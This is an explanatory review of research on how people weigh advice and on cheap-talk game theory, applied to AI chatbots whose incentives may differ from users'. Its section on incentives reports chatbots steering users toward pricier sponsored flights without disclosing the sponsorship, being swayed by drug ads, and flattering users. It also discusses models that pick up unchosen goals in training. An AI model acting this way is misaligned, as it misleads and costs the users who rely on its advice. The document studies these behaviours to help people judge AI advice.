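# How people weigh confident advice from AI systems whose incentives may differ from theirs

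## Advice, confidence and conflicting incentives: the basic ideas and measures

Research on advice-taking studies how people use someone else's opinion when making a decision. It began with human advisers and now also covers AI systems, especially chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent answers. The adviser is the person or AI system that gives a recommendation, and the advisee is the person who decides. The advisee has to judge how likely the adviser is to be right and whether the adviser has a conflict of interest, meaning a reward that gives it a reason to recommend something other than what is best for the advisee. How certain the adviser sounds is relevant to both judgments but is not enough to settle either.

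### The judge-adviser experiment

Most psychological experiments on advice use one design, the judge-adviser system. A participant estimates a quantity, for instance the distance between two cities. The experimenter then shows the participant an adviser's estimate of the same quantity, and the participant gives a final estimate, sometimes with a payment for accuracy. Because the first estimate is on record, the experimenter can work out how far the advice moved it:

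weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 112 has moved 12 of the 40 units toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the advisee ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the advisee adopted it.

When a person's own estimate and the advice are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², a final estimate with weight w on the advice has an error variance of (1 − w)²σ² + w²σ². This is smallest at w = 0.5, where it is half the variance of either estimate alone. People usually give advice less weight than this, a pattern psychologists call egocentric discounting. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346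 results from 129 samples, with 17,296 participants, and found an average weight of 0.39. They also found signs of publication bias, which suggest that the true average is even lower.

Of the factors Bailey and colleagues could test, what participants were told about the adviser mattered most. Participants gave the advice a weight of 32% when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it suggested middling advice and 48% when it suggested good advice. These differences show the effect of the advisers' reputation, not their actual accuracy, which was recorded for only about a third of the results, too few for the main analysis.

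It is less clear why people discount advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two explanations that can both hold: people anchor on the number they gave first, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, offers a more charitable explanation. Participants would earn more in the laboratory if they took more advice, but they bring habits from a world where too much trust can do them serious harm. A simple calculation gives this view some support. If the advice may also be pushed up or down by about as much as an honest error, in a direction the advisee cannot guess, its variance doubles and the best weight on it falls from 1/2 to 1/3, close to the weight people actually give.

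Suspicion of an adviser's motives cannot fully explain why people underweight advice, though. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), the advisers were openly artificial and were given no motives. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting, saw an adviser's judgement, decided again and then learned the right answer. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the advice deserved a weight of about 0.5, but participants gave it 0.36. They may have brought a habit of caution from elsewhere, but these advisers had given them no reason for it.

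Some older experiments found that people give advice from algorithms less weight than human advice ("algorithm aversion"), while others found that they give it more ("algorithm appreciation"). With current chatbots, the result still depends on who the human adviser is. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students how much of a news article a human had written. The students gave more weight to ChatGPT's estimate than to a fellow student's. Whether they gave more weight to ChatGPT or to linguistic experts changed from one wave of the experiment to the next.

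A single weight can be misleading. If the first estimate is 100 and the advice is 102, moving one unit toward the advice gives a weight of 0.5, so researchers often drop cases where the gap is small. They also usually set moves away from the advice to zero, which hides outright rejection. An average weight of 0.4 can come from a hundred people who each move 40% of the way to the advice, or from forty who adopt it fully and sixty who ignore it. The result also depends on the method. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, estimates the weight on a personal AI's recommendation at 0.55 with a fitted model, and at 0.41 with the standard ratio after excluding small gaps and limiting values to between 0 and 1.

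### Stated confidence and calibration

Advisers usually indicate how sure they are, through a percentage, a label such as "high confidence", or their tone. Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the adviser is right, so that claims made with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. An adviser who says "90%" and is right 60% of the time is overconfident. An advisee who knows this record can correct for it by reading each "90%" as 60%.

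An adviser who is right on 70% of questions and says "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but the advisee cannot use that confidence to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The adviser would also need to be more confident when right than when wrong, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity.

Zonca and colleagues designed advisers to separate the effects of accuracy, average confidence and sensitivity, meaning how closely confidence tracks accuracy. One adviser was as accurate as the participant but 20 percentage points more confident on average. Another had ordinary average confidence, but its confidence rose and fell with its accuracy. Participants moved further towards advisers with high average confidence, whether or not those advisers were more accurate. They also gave too little weight to advice when an adviser was unusually confident by its own standards, even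 though those were the times when its confidence was most informative. In a second experiment, participants saw each adviser's accuracy, average confidence and sensitivity beforehand, next to their own, and still made the same errors. Participants lost the most accuracy with good advisers. In the first experiment, those paired with a more accurate adviser finished 12 percentage points below the accuracy that a statistical model reached from the same information.

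A calibration score also depends on the questions used to compute it. A chatbot could be well calibrated on thousands of neutral questions but badly calibrated on the few where its operator earns a commission, and those few would barely change its overall score.

### Trust and reliance

Surveys often ask people whether they trust AI advice, but the answers are a poor guide to how people use it. Lee and See write in *Trust in automation*, a much-used review of how people work with automated systems, that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They define trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. (Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's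 trust and a system's abilities, which is different from the calibration of stated confidence.) People can also rely on a system more than they trust it, since they use tools to save time or effort, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out.

Questionnaire ratings of an adviser can suggest more influence than the adviser has on people's decisions. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also as more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. Donations did not differ between the three conditions.

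Overreliance is the behaviour of following wrong advice when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew followed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Underreliance is the behaviour of rejecting advice that is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched the literature for experiments that measured either behaviour objectively, and kept 22 of the 729 search results.

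Weight on advice can't be used to identify overreliance unless the true value is also known. In the earlier example, the advisee moved from 100 to 112 on hearing 140, a weight of 0.3. If the true value is 130, that move cut the error from 30 to 18, and following the advice fully would have cut it to 10. If the true value is 105, the same move raised the error from 5 to 7.

Outside the laboratory, researchers often have no first estimate from the user to compare with, so they have to work from what users type after receiving advice. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified 368,644 replies that users gave to checkable claims or recommendations from chatbots. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies, and carried on without doing either in the other 71%. This suggests that users don't openly question most chatbot advice in the conversation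 itself. The 71% doesn't measure overreliance, however, because some of those users may have checked elsewhere and many of the answers were presumably right.

### How an AI adviser's incentives can differ from the user's

A human adviser with a conflict of interest usually wants something, most often money. An AI system's advice can be biased even if the system itself wants nothing. The most obvious cause is that the model follows instructions from the company that deploys it, and that company wants to make money.

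*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicting incentives with a simulated flight-booking assistant. The system prompt, which a company places ahead of the user's messages and the user never sees, included a request to favour certain sponsoring airlines but left the final choice to the model. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a cheap one and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Models rarely lied about the facts of a flight, but several often failed to mention the sponsorship. The newest models tested date from late 2025, and the prompts were written for the study, so the percentages don't estimate how any commercial chatbot behaves today. They do show that a mild request in the system prompt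 can lead a model to recommend a more expensive flight.

Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. OpenAI, which has begun to show advertisements to some users, states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that they do not influence the chatbot's answers. That may well be true, but users cannot confirm it from inside a conversation, so they have to estimate how likely it is.

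Training is another source of conflicting incentives. Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers and then adjust the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. This rewards approval, which usually goes with benefit to the user, but not where the truth is unwelcome or the rater cannot check it. Raters may also prefer an answer that sounds sure. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must act in someone else's interest. On that account, a conflict exists where the developer gains from keeping users engaged and also controls the model's training and persona, but training on signals that track users' benefit creates no conflict. Correcting one bad behaviour improves the answers but leaves the developer's conflict in place, because the developer makes the next decision under the same pressure.

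The last possible source of conflicting incentives is a goal that a model acquired in training although nobody chose it. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and more than one goal can produce the same scores. For example, a model that had learned to make users feel that their questions were settled would usually behave like one that had learned to answer them. This source is the hardest to study because researchers do not usually have a copy of the model without the unwanted goal for comparison. With a sponsorship instruction, they can delete the instruction and see how the advice changes.

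For the user, these sources of conflicting incentives differ mainly in the direction they bias the advice. A sponsor's instruction biases it towards a product, and the user can sometimes guess which one. Training for approval biases it towards what the user already seems to think, so an AI system's agreement is weaker evidence that the user is right than it feels. A goal that nobody chose could bias the advice in any direction.

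### How much a suspected conflict should lower belief

Suppose an advisee must choose between two options, X and Y, each equally likely to be the better one. An honest adviser recommends the better option 90% of the time. If the advisee is certain that the adviser is honest, a recommendation of X should raise the advisee's belief that X is better from 50% to 90%.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the adviser would recommend X whatever the facts. Imagine 200 such decisions, 100 in which X is better and 100 in which Y is:

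| | Adviser who always recommends X | Honest adviser | All recommendations of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is better (100) | 50 recommend X | 45 recommend X, 5 recommend Y | 95 |
| Y is better (100) | 50 recommend X | 5 recommend X, 45 recommend Y | 55 |

The advisee hears "X" 150 times, and X is the better option in 95 of them. Belief in X should therefore rise to 95/150, or about 63%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

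P(X is better | "X") = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) / [(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1)] = 0.95 / 1.50 ≈ 0.63

The fall is steep because a recommendation of X is also evidence about the adviser. Of the 150 times the advisee hears "X", 100 come from the conflicted adviser, who would have said it anyway, so hearing "X" raises the chance of a conflict from one half to two thirds.

More generally, if q is the chance that the adviser pushes X regardless and a is the accuracy of an honest adviser, belief in X after hearing "X" should be (q + (1 − q)a) / (1 + q). With a at 0.9, a 10% chance that the adviser pushes X regardless lowers belief from 90% to about 83%. At q = 1, the advice carries no information, so belief stays at 50%.

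At 63%, X is still the better bet if the two mistakes cost the same, but often they do not. Suppose acting on the recommendation gains $100 if X is better and loses $200 if it is not, while doing nothing costs nothing. At 90%, the expected gain from acting is $70. At 63%, acting has an expected loss of about $10, so the advisee should not act on the recommendation.

Only the honest adviser ever recommends Y, and that recommendation is right 45 times out of 50, so it deserves the full 90% confidence. Advice that goes against the adviser's suspected interest therefore needs no discount for bias.

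The calculation assumes that the conflicted adviser always says "X". The adviser could just as easily say "X, and I am 90% sure", and the result would still be 63% if an honest adviser used the same words. An adviser that expected its advice to be discounted might choose its words more carefully, and game theory is needed to work out what it could then lead an advisee to believe.

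## What a biased adviser can credibly say: the cheap-talk model

Economists use cheap-talk models to study advisers who expect the advisee to be suspicious. Cheap talk means messages that are free to send, don't commit anyone to anything, and that the listener can't check. A chatbot's "I'm 95% sure" is cheap talk if neither the chatbot nor its operator loses anything by having said it.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that messages like this can be informative. Talk has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, but people act on what they hear, and a mistaken action can hurt the speaker as well as the listener. In the paper's example, a company, Rayco, has to give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays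 more and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

Many conflicts of interest fall between these extremes. An adviser may want the advisee to go somewhat further than is best for the advisee, but not disastrously so. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such an adviser can communicate.

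### The model

Suppose an insurer's chatbot advises a customer on how much home cover to buy, on a scale from 0 (the minimum) to 1 (the maximum). The amount that is best for the customer is ω, which economists call the state. The chatbot learns ω from its questions about the house. The customer knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chatbot sends a message, and the customer then buys an amount a. Their losses are:

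customer's loss = (a − ω)²

adviser's loss = (a − ω − b)²

The bias, b, is the distance between the purchase the adviser wants and the one best for the customer. The insurer earns more from larger policies, but a customer with far too much cover will eventually cancel, so the insurer wants the customer to buy slightly more than is best for them. With a bias of 0.04, it would like a customer who needs 0.50 to buy 0.54. Crawford and Sobel allowed for a wider range of preferences, but economists usually teach this version, with squared losses and equally likely states.

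### Why full honesty fails

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Full honesty, in which the chatbot always reports ω and the customer always buys the amount reported, is not an equilibrium, because the chatbot could report ω + b instead and cut its loss from b² to zero.

The customer could respond by subtracting b from each report, but then the chatbot would do better to add 2b. As Farrell and Rabin point out, the speaker can add back whatever amount the listener subtracts.

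The problem arises partly because the adviser can exaggerate by small amounts. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at MIT, gives an example in which the state can be only 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If the bias is 3/16, an adviser who sees 0 wants an action of 3/16. That is closer to 1/4 than to 0, so the adviser reports 1/4. If the bias were less than 1/8, half the gap between neighboring values, even the smallest exaggeration would lead to an action further from the adviser's ideal than the truth would, so the adviser would be honest.

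### How vague messages can be credible

The insurance scale is continuous, but vague messages can divide it into steps. Suppose the customer and the chatbot divide the scale into intervals, and the chatbot reports only which interval contains ω. The customer's best response is to buy the midpoint of that interval. The chatbot can still name the wrong interval, but this would move the purchase all the way to another midpoint, which may be too large an exaggeration to benefit the chatbot.

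For this to work, the boundaries between the intervals have to be in the right places. Take a boundary at t, with an interval of length L below it and one of length R above it. If ω is exactly t, naming the lower interval leads to a purchase of t − L/2, and naming the upper interval leads to t + R/2. The adviser's ideal is t + b. At the boundary the two purchases must be equally far from this ideal. If the upper one were closer, an adviser who saw a state slightly below t would also name the upper interval, which would be a lie. If the lower one were closer, an adviser who saw a state slightly above t would name the lower interval. The distances are equal when:

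b + L/2 = R/2 − b, and therefore R = L + 4b

Each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it.

This rule limits how many intervals can fit on the scale. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. So:

ℓ₁ = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)] / N

The lowest interval must have a positive length, which requires N(N − 1) < 1/(2b). Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, who use the model as a benchmark for language models, give the largest number of intervals as:

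N = ⌈−1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

The brackets mean that the result is rounded up to a whole number.

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium in their model has this interval form, but the intervals' lengths follow the 4b rule only in the version described here. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that these equilibria exist. They published a corrected proof, and the theorem still holds.

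### Two worked examples

With a bias of 0.04, N(N − 1) must be less than 12.5, so the scale can be divided into at most four intervals. The lowest of the four has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each of the others is 0.16 longer than the one before.

| Best amount for the customer (ω) | Length of interval | Customer buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 |
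| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 |

Suppose the customer needs 0.50, so the insurer would like to sell 0.54. If the chatbot names the correct interval, the customer buys 0.345, which is 0.195 below the insurer's ideal. If it names the top interval, the customer buys 0.755, which is 0.215 above the ideal, so the chatbot does better to tell the truth.

When the bias is 0.12, only two intervals fit, and their lengths are 0.26 and 0.74. The customer buys 0.13 after the lower message and 0.63 after the higher one.

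When the state lies in an interval of length ℓ, buying the midpoint gives an average squared error of ℓ²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the interval adds ℓ³/12 to the customer's expected loss. Summed over all intervals, the expected loss is about 0.013 with a bias of 0.04 and 0.035 with a bias of 0.12. A customer who learned nothing would buy 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Advice from an adviser whose bias the customer knows therefore reduces the expected loss by 84% in the first example and 58% in the second.

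The adviser also loses from the vagueness. Its expected loss is the customer's plus b², or 0.0148 with a bias of 0.04. If it could guarantee honest reports, the customer would buy exactly ω and the adviser would lose only b², or 0.0016. But it cannot guarantee them, because once it has seen ω it would gain by exaggerating to a customer who believed it.

In both examples, claims in the direction of the bias are the vaguest. With a bias of 0.04, a message that the customer needs almost no cover is accurate to within 0.01 of the scale. A message that the customer needs a lot of cover spans almost half the scale and accounts for about three quarters of the customer's expected loss. The chatbot could sound much more exact, telling one customer "0.83" and another "0.61", but both should conclude only that they need more than 0.51.

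As the bias grows, the scale can be divided into fewer intervals: at most seven at a bias of 0.01, three at 0.08 and one from 0.25 upwards. A single interval covering the whole scale carries no information, an outcome economists call babbling. The limit is 0.25 because, at that bias, an adviser who knows that the customer needs no extra cover wants the customer to buy 0.25, which is halfway between 0 and the 0.5 that an uninformed customer buys. With any larger bias, even this adviser prefers to leave the customer uninformed, so no adviser has a reason to send a low message.

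Much of the customer's loss in these examples comes from justified suspicion. A customer who bought whatever an adviser with a bias of 0.25 wanted would have an expected loss of at most 0.0625, less than the 0.083 from ignoring the advice. But this arrangement is unstable, because a customer told to buy 0.75 would know that 0.50 was the right amount and buy that instead, and the adviser would then start to exaggerate more. When the bias is small, an advisee can lose less by obeying than by being suspicious, since suspicion makes the advice vague.

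### Why "99% sure" can tell the advisee nothing

Many advisers gain whenever someone follows their recommendation, whether or not it was right. A seller who earns the same commission on every sale is in this position.

Suppose a shopping assistant that earns a commission on every sale recommends a product to a customer. The customer gains $100 by buying the product if it is suitable and loses $200 if it isn't, so they should buy only if the chance that it is suitable is above two thirds. The assistant has compared the product with the customer's needs and calculated this chance, which is equally likely to be 99%, 60% or 21%.

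If the assistant always stated its true confidence, customers would buy only after hearing "99% sure". They would gain an average of $97 per purchase, or about $32 per customer counting those who don't buy. But if customers buy whenever they hear "99% sure", the assistant gains by saying it to everyone. The product suits 60% of all customers, so those who still trusted the claim would lose an average of $20 each. They would do better to ignore it and not buy.

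Choosing different words wouldn't help. If two messages led to different chances of a sale, the assistant would always send the more persuasive one, whatever it knew. All the messages it actually uses must therefore lead to the same chance of a sale. Wolitzky states the general result that no equilibrium is informative if the adviser always prefers one of two actions. After hearing "99% sure", the customer should still believe that the chance is 60%, as they did before the assistant said anything.

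The same argument applies to labels, tone and expressions of doubt. If "I'm fairly sure, but do check the size" persuaded more customers than "99% sure", the assistant would say that to everyone instead. An adviser of this kind can hedge as easily as it can express confidence, so hedging doesn't make it more credible.

The assistant would benefit from being able to commit to a recommendation policy. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) model a firm that commits to a policy consumers can observe. Among the consumers who are particular about the product, half are a good match for it. The firm recommends the product to all the good matches and to a share β of the bad ones. A recommendation then raises a consumer's belief that the product is a good match from 1/2 to 1/(1 + β). If β is 0.5, belief rises to two thirds, just high enough to justify the purchase in the shopping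 example. If β is 1, the firm recommends the product to everyone and belief stays at 1/2. An adviser that can't commit has a reason to recommend the product to each additional bad match, so β ends up at 1.

### When interests partly coincide

The shopping assistant and the customer both want a sale when the product is suitable, but that agreement isn't enough to make the assistant's advice informative. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, study a choice among several actions when there are two possible states. They find that the most important factor is how the value of each action changes between the states. If a change of state makes an action more attractive to the advisee but less attractive to the adviser, compared with the alternatives, no information can pass between them. This is true even if they rank all the actions identically in one of the states.

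Farrell and Rabin's view that talk can still help applies once the adviser shares some of the cost of a mistake. Suppose the shopping assistant's operator earns $30 from each sale but loses $60 whenever a product turns out to be unsuitable, because the customer returns it. The operator bears this cost whatever the assistant said, so the advice is still cheap talk. The operator now gains from a sale, on average, only if the chance that the product is suitable is above 50%, so the assistant will recommend the product when the chance is 99% or 60%, but not when it is 21%.

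A recommendation now means that the chance is either 99% or 60%, for an average of 79.5%, which is high enough for the customer to buy. The advice is worth about $26 per customer, compared with $32 from full honesty and nothing from babbling. The assistant still inflates its stated confidence. It has the same reason to say "99% sure" in both of the cases where it wants a sale, so the customer should read "99%" as about 80%. As in the insurance example, the customer learns only which broad group the case belongs to.

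An adviser can also give credible advice about which product to buy even when its advice about whether to buy at all isn't credible. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products and a customer who will buy at most one. The value of each product to the customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The seller knows the value of both products and wants a sale, but doesn't care which product the customer chooses, so it can honestly say which is better. Both sides gain from this advice, because the recommended product has an expected value of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a product chosen at random, and the chance of a sale also rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

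This depends on the seller having no preference between the products. Wolitzky warns that even slight preferences might determine what the seller says, and it isn't clear that the seller would still rank the products honestly. A sponsorship, like those in the flight-booking test described earlier, creates such a preference. A shopping assistant that earns more from a particular brand may therefore give a less trustworthy ranking than one that earns the same commission on every item.

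### Why babbling is always possible

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the adviser's messages contain no information and the advisee ignores them. This is true even when the two want exactly the same thing. The adviser gains nothing by making messages informative if the advisee ignores them all, and the advisee is right to ignore messages that contain no information, so neither can do better by changing their behaviour alone.

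The insurance example has an equilibrium for every number of intervals up to the maximum, so with a bias of 0.04 there could be one, two, three or four intervals. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the adviser sees the state, both sides expect to do best with the largest number. Wolitzky describes another reason to expect this equilibrium. An adviser who sees a state of 0 would like to say so if the customer would otherwise buy 0.5, and the customer has little reason to doubt it, because the adviser's bias is upwards. The equilibrium with the most intervals is the only one in which this adviser gains nothing by saying so.

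Farrell and Rabin argue that babbling is implausible when interests coincide. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. If Sally has no reason to lie, Rayco could treat "my ability is high" as noise only by ignoring what the words usually mean. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, Rayco has good reason not to believe her, even though it understands what she is saying.

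Farrell and Rabin also argue that people won't always share as much as their incentives allow. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks Rayco should carry out. She earns more if Rayco hires her as a manager, before she has told it which task to choose, than if it hires her for the right task. In one equilibrium she reveals the answer, but this requires Rayco to interpret even "I won't tell you" as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin think she would more likely keep quiet. The number of intervals in Crawford and Sobel's model is therefore best read as an upper limit on what an adviser can credibly communicate, and real conversations between fully strategic people could convey less.

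### What the results assume

These results assume that the advisee knows the size and direction of the bias, but chatbot users often know neither. In the shopping example where the assistant bears no cost for returns, suppose the customer thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is honest and always states its true confidence. By the same reasoning as in the earlier calculation with X and Y, hearing "99% sure" should raise the customer's belief that the product is suitable from 60% to about 70%, just enough to justify buying. If the customer put the chance of an honest assistant below about 38%, they should not buy. "99% sure" therefore carries no information at all only when the advisee is certain that the adviser wants to be followed regardless.

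The model also assumes that the adviser knows the state exactly, whereas a real AI adviser may simply be overconfident.

The model assumes that both sides are fully rational and expect each other to be. An advisee who took the shopping assistant's claims at face value would buy every time and lose $20 on average, and an adviser who dislikes lying might reveal more than its incentives justify. The adviser sends one message to an advisee it will never meet again, so it has no reputation to protect. Nobody checks the message afterwards or compares it with another adviser's. Economists also study the opposite case, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes as one where speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify what they say. Most real advice falls between that case and pure cheap talk.

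Farrell and Rabin noted that people seem to lie less, and to question one another's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. Economists have tested this by having people play Crawford and Sobel's game for money in the laboratory.

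## How people and language models play the cheap-talk game

In a laboratory version of Crawford and Sobel's game, the experimenter chooses the bias and knows the true state, so can measure how much the adviser reveals and how much the advisee believes. Cai and Wang ran one of the main tests in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; journal version 2006).

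### How much people reveal and believe

The participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, played in pairs through computers. In each round, the computer drew a number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it only to the adviser. The adviser sent a message such as "The number I received is 9", which did not have to be true. Advisers could also list several numbers and let the computer pick one to send. The advisee then chose an action from 1 to 9.

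The advisee earned 110 points for choosing the secret number and fewer the further their choice was from it. The adviser earned the most when the advisee chose the secret number plus the bias. Both players knew the bias, and both saw the secret number after each round. They then moved to new partners, so nobody could build a reputation.

Cai and Wang used biases of 0.5, 1.2, 2 and 4. In the most informative equilibrium, an adviser with a bias of 0.5 tells the truth. With a bias of 1.2, the adviser reveals only whether the number is above 3. With a bias of 2, the adviser reveals only whether it is 1, and with a bias of 4, nothing. The table compares the correlations in this equilibrium with the ones Cai and Wang observed. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

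| Bias | Secret number and message: equilibrium / observed | Message and action: equilibrium / observed | Secret number and action: equilibrium / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, advisers revealed less and advisees believed less when the bias was larger. But at every bias above 0.5, messages were more informative about the secret number than they would be in equilibrium, and advisees followed them more closely, a pattern economists call overcommunication. The extra information did not always improve decisions. At biases of 1.2 and 2, advisees' actions matched the secret number slightly less well than in equilibrium. Cai and Wang attribute this to mismatched pairs, in which a suspicious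 advisee discounts an honest message or a trusting one believes an exaggeration.

A bias of 4 is half the width of the scale, and the advisee should then ignore the adviser and choose 5 every time. Over 580 rounds, this is what happened instead:

| Message | Times sent | Average secret number | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
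| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Advisees discounted the high messages, but not by enough, and their actions were on average about 0.6 above the secret number. Oddly, the secret number was lower on average when the message was "5" than when it was "3". Many advisers who saw a 1 added their bias of 4. Of the 115 messages sent after a 1, 35 were "5" and only 19 were true.

Cai and Wang also calculated what advisees would have earned by responding to messages in different ways in a session of 31 rounds with this bias. An advisee who took every message literally would have averaged 58 points a round, one who ignored them all would have averaged 72, and one who knew the actual pattern of lies and responded perfectly would have averaged 77. The real advisees averaged 66, so they would typically have earned more by ignoring the messages, even though the messages contained useful information.

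Advisees didn't improve with practice. They averaged 68 points in the first five rounds and 62 in the last six, and Cai and Wang found no clear trend in either side's behaviour.

### Which results recur

Blume, Lai and Lim (2020) describe two recurring experimental results in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*. Advisers reveal more when their interests are closer to the advisee's, as the theory predicts. When their interests are far apart, advisers reveal more and advisees rely on the advice more than the theory predicts, which is called overcommunication. Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji had found the first result earlier, in a game with four states. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among participants in Taiwan, in games with five states and with three.

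In one experiment in the survey, Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz paired a seller who knew the quality of an asset with a buyer who didn't. Their interests conflicted so strongly that, in theory, talk should have been useless and no trade should have taken place. When sellers could talk, buyers often believed their optimistic claims and bid too much, sometimes more than the asset was worth. More sales went through, mainly because buyers overpaid rather than because they had learned the quality.

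It is less clear whether experience corrects this. Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle ran longer games and also showed participants how the whole group had behaved. According to Cai and Wang, advisers in those games became more guarded over time and advisees less gullible. But the survey also describes a stable pattern of "sucker behavior" in the same experiments, in which advisees kept following recommendations even when the advice itself showed that another action would serve them better.

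The advisers in Cai and Wang's game revealed information mainly because their lies varied with the truth. Someone who saw a 1, for example, tended to tell a smaller number than someone who saw a 7. Blume, Lai and Lim describe these advisers as "excessively truthful", but at a bias of 4, when the secret number was below 9 and there was room to exaggerate, only 77 of 468 messages were true, fewer than if the messages had been chosen at random.

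### Why people overcommunicate

One explanation is that people dislike lying. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whose model the survey describes, add a cost that rises with the size of the lie. A simple version shows how this changes the game. Suppose an adviser who sees ω and sends the message m has a loss of

(a − ω − b)² + k(m − ω)²

where k is how much the adviser minds lying. Suppose also that the advisee expects every message to be too high by c, and subtracts c. If the adviser inflates a little more than expected, the action moves closer to the adviser's ideal, but the lie gets bigger. These two effects balance when c = b/k. Every adviser then exaggerates by the same amount, and an advisee who knows this amount learns the exact state. An advisee who takes the message literally ends up too high by b/k. The survey calls this "language inflation". It requires a scale with no upper limit,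 since an adviser at the top of a limited scale has no room to exaggerate.

Another explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. Cai and Wang start from an adviser who tells the truth and an advisee who believes it. An adviser who thinks one step further expects to be believed, so they add their bias to the true number to get the action they want. An advisee who expects this subtracts the bias. At the next step, the adviser always says "9" and the advisee always chooses 5. On this account, overcommunication comes from people who stop before that step.

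Cai and Wang assigned a participant to one of these types if about 60% or more of their choices fitted it. Of 32 people in the adviser's role, 2 told the truth, 8 added the bias, 10 always said "9", 4 responded almost perfectly to how advisees actually behaved, and 8 fitted no type. In the advisee's role, 3 of the 32 believed what they heard and 11 ignored it.

Both participants who consistently told the truth as advisers were also among the three who believed other people's messages. This suggests that they were not thinking strategically at all, because someone who understood the game but disliked lying would have told the truth and still distrusted others. However, two people are very weak evidence.

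Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Participants made decisions in teams, and the experiment included both strategic communication and communication where strategy played no part. In the strategic part, the vast majority of truthful messages were also the best response to what the adviser believed. Telling the truth is therefore weak evidence of a dislike of lying. For instance, an adviser in Cai and Wang's game who sees a 9 and says "9" is both truthful and selfish.

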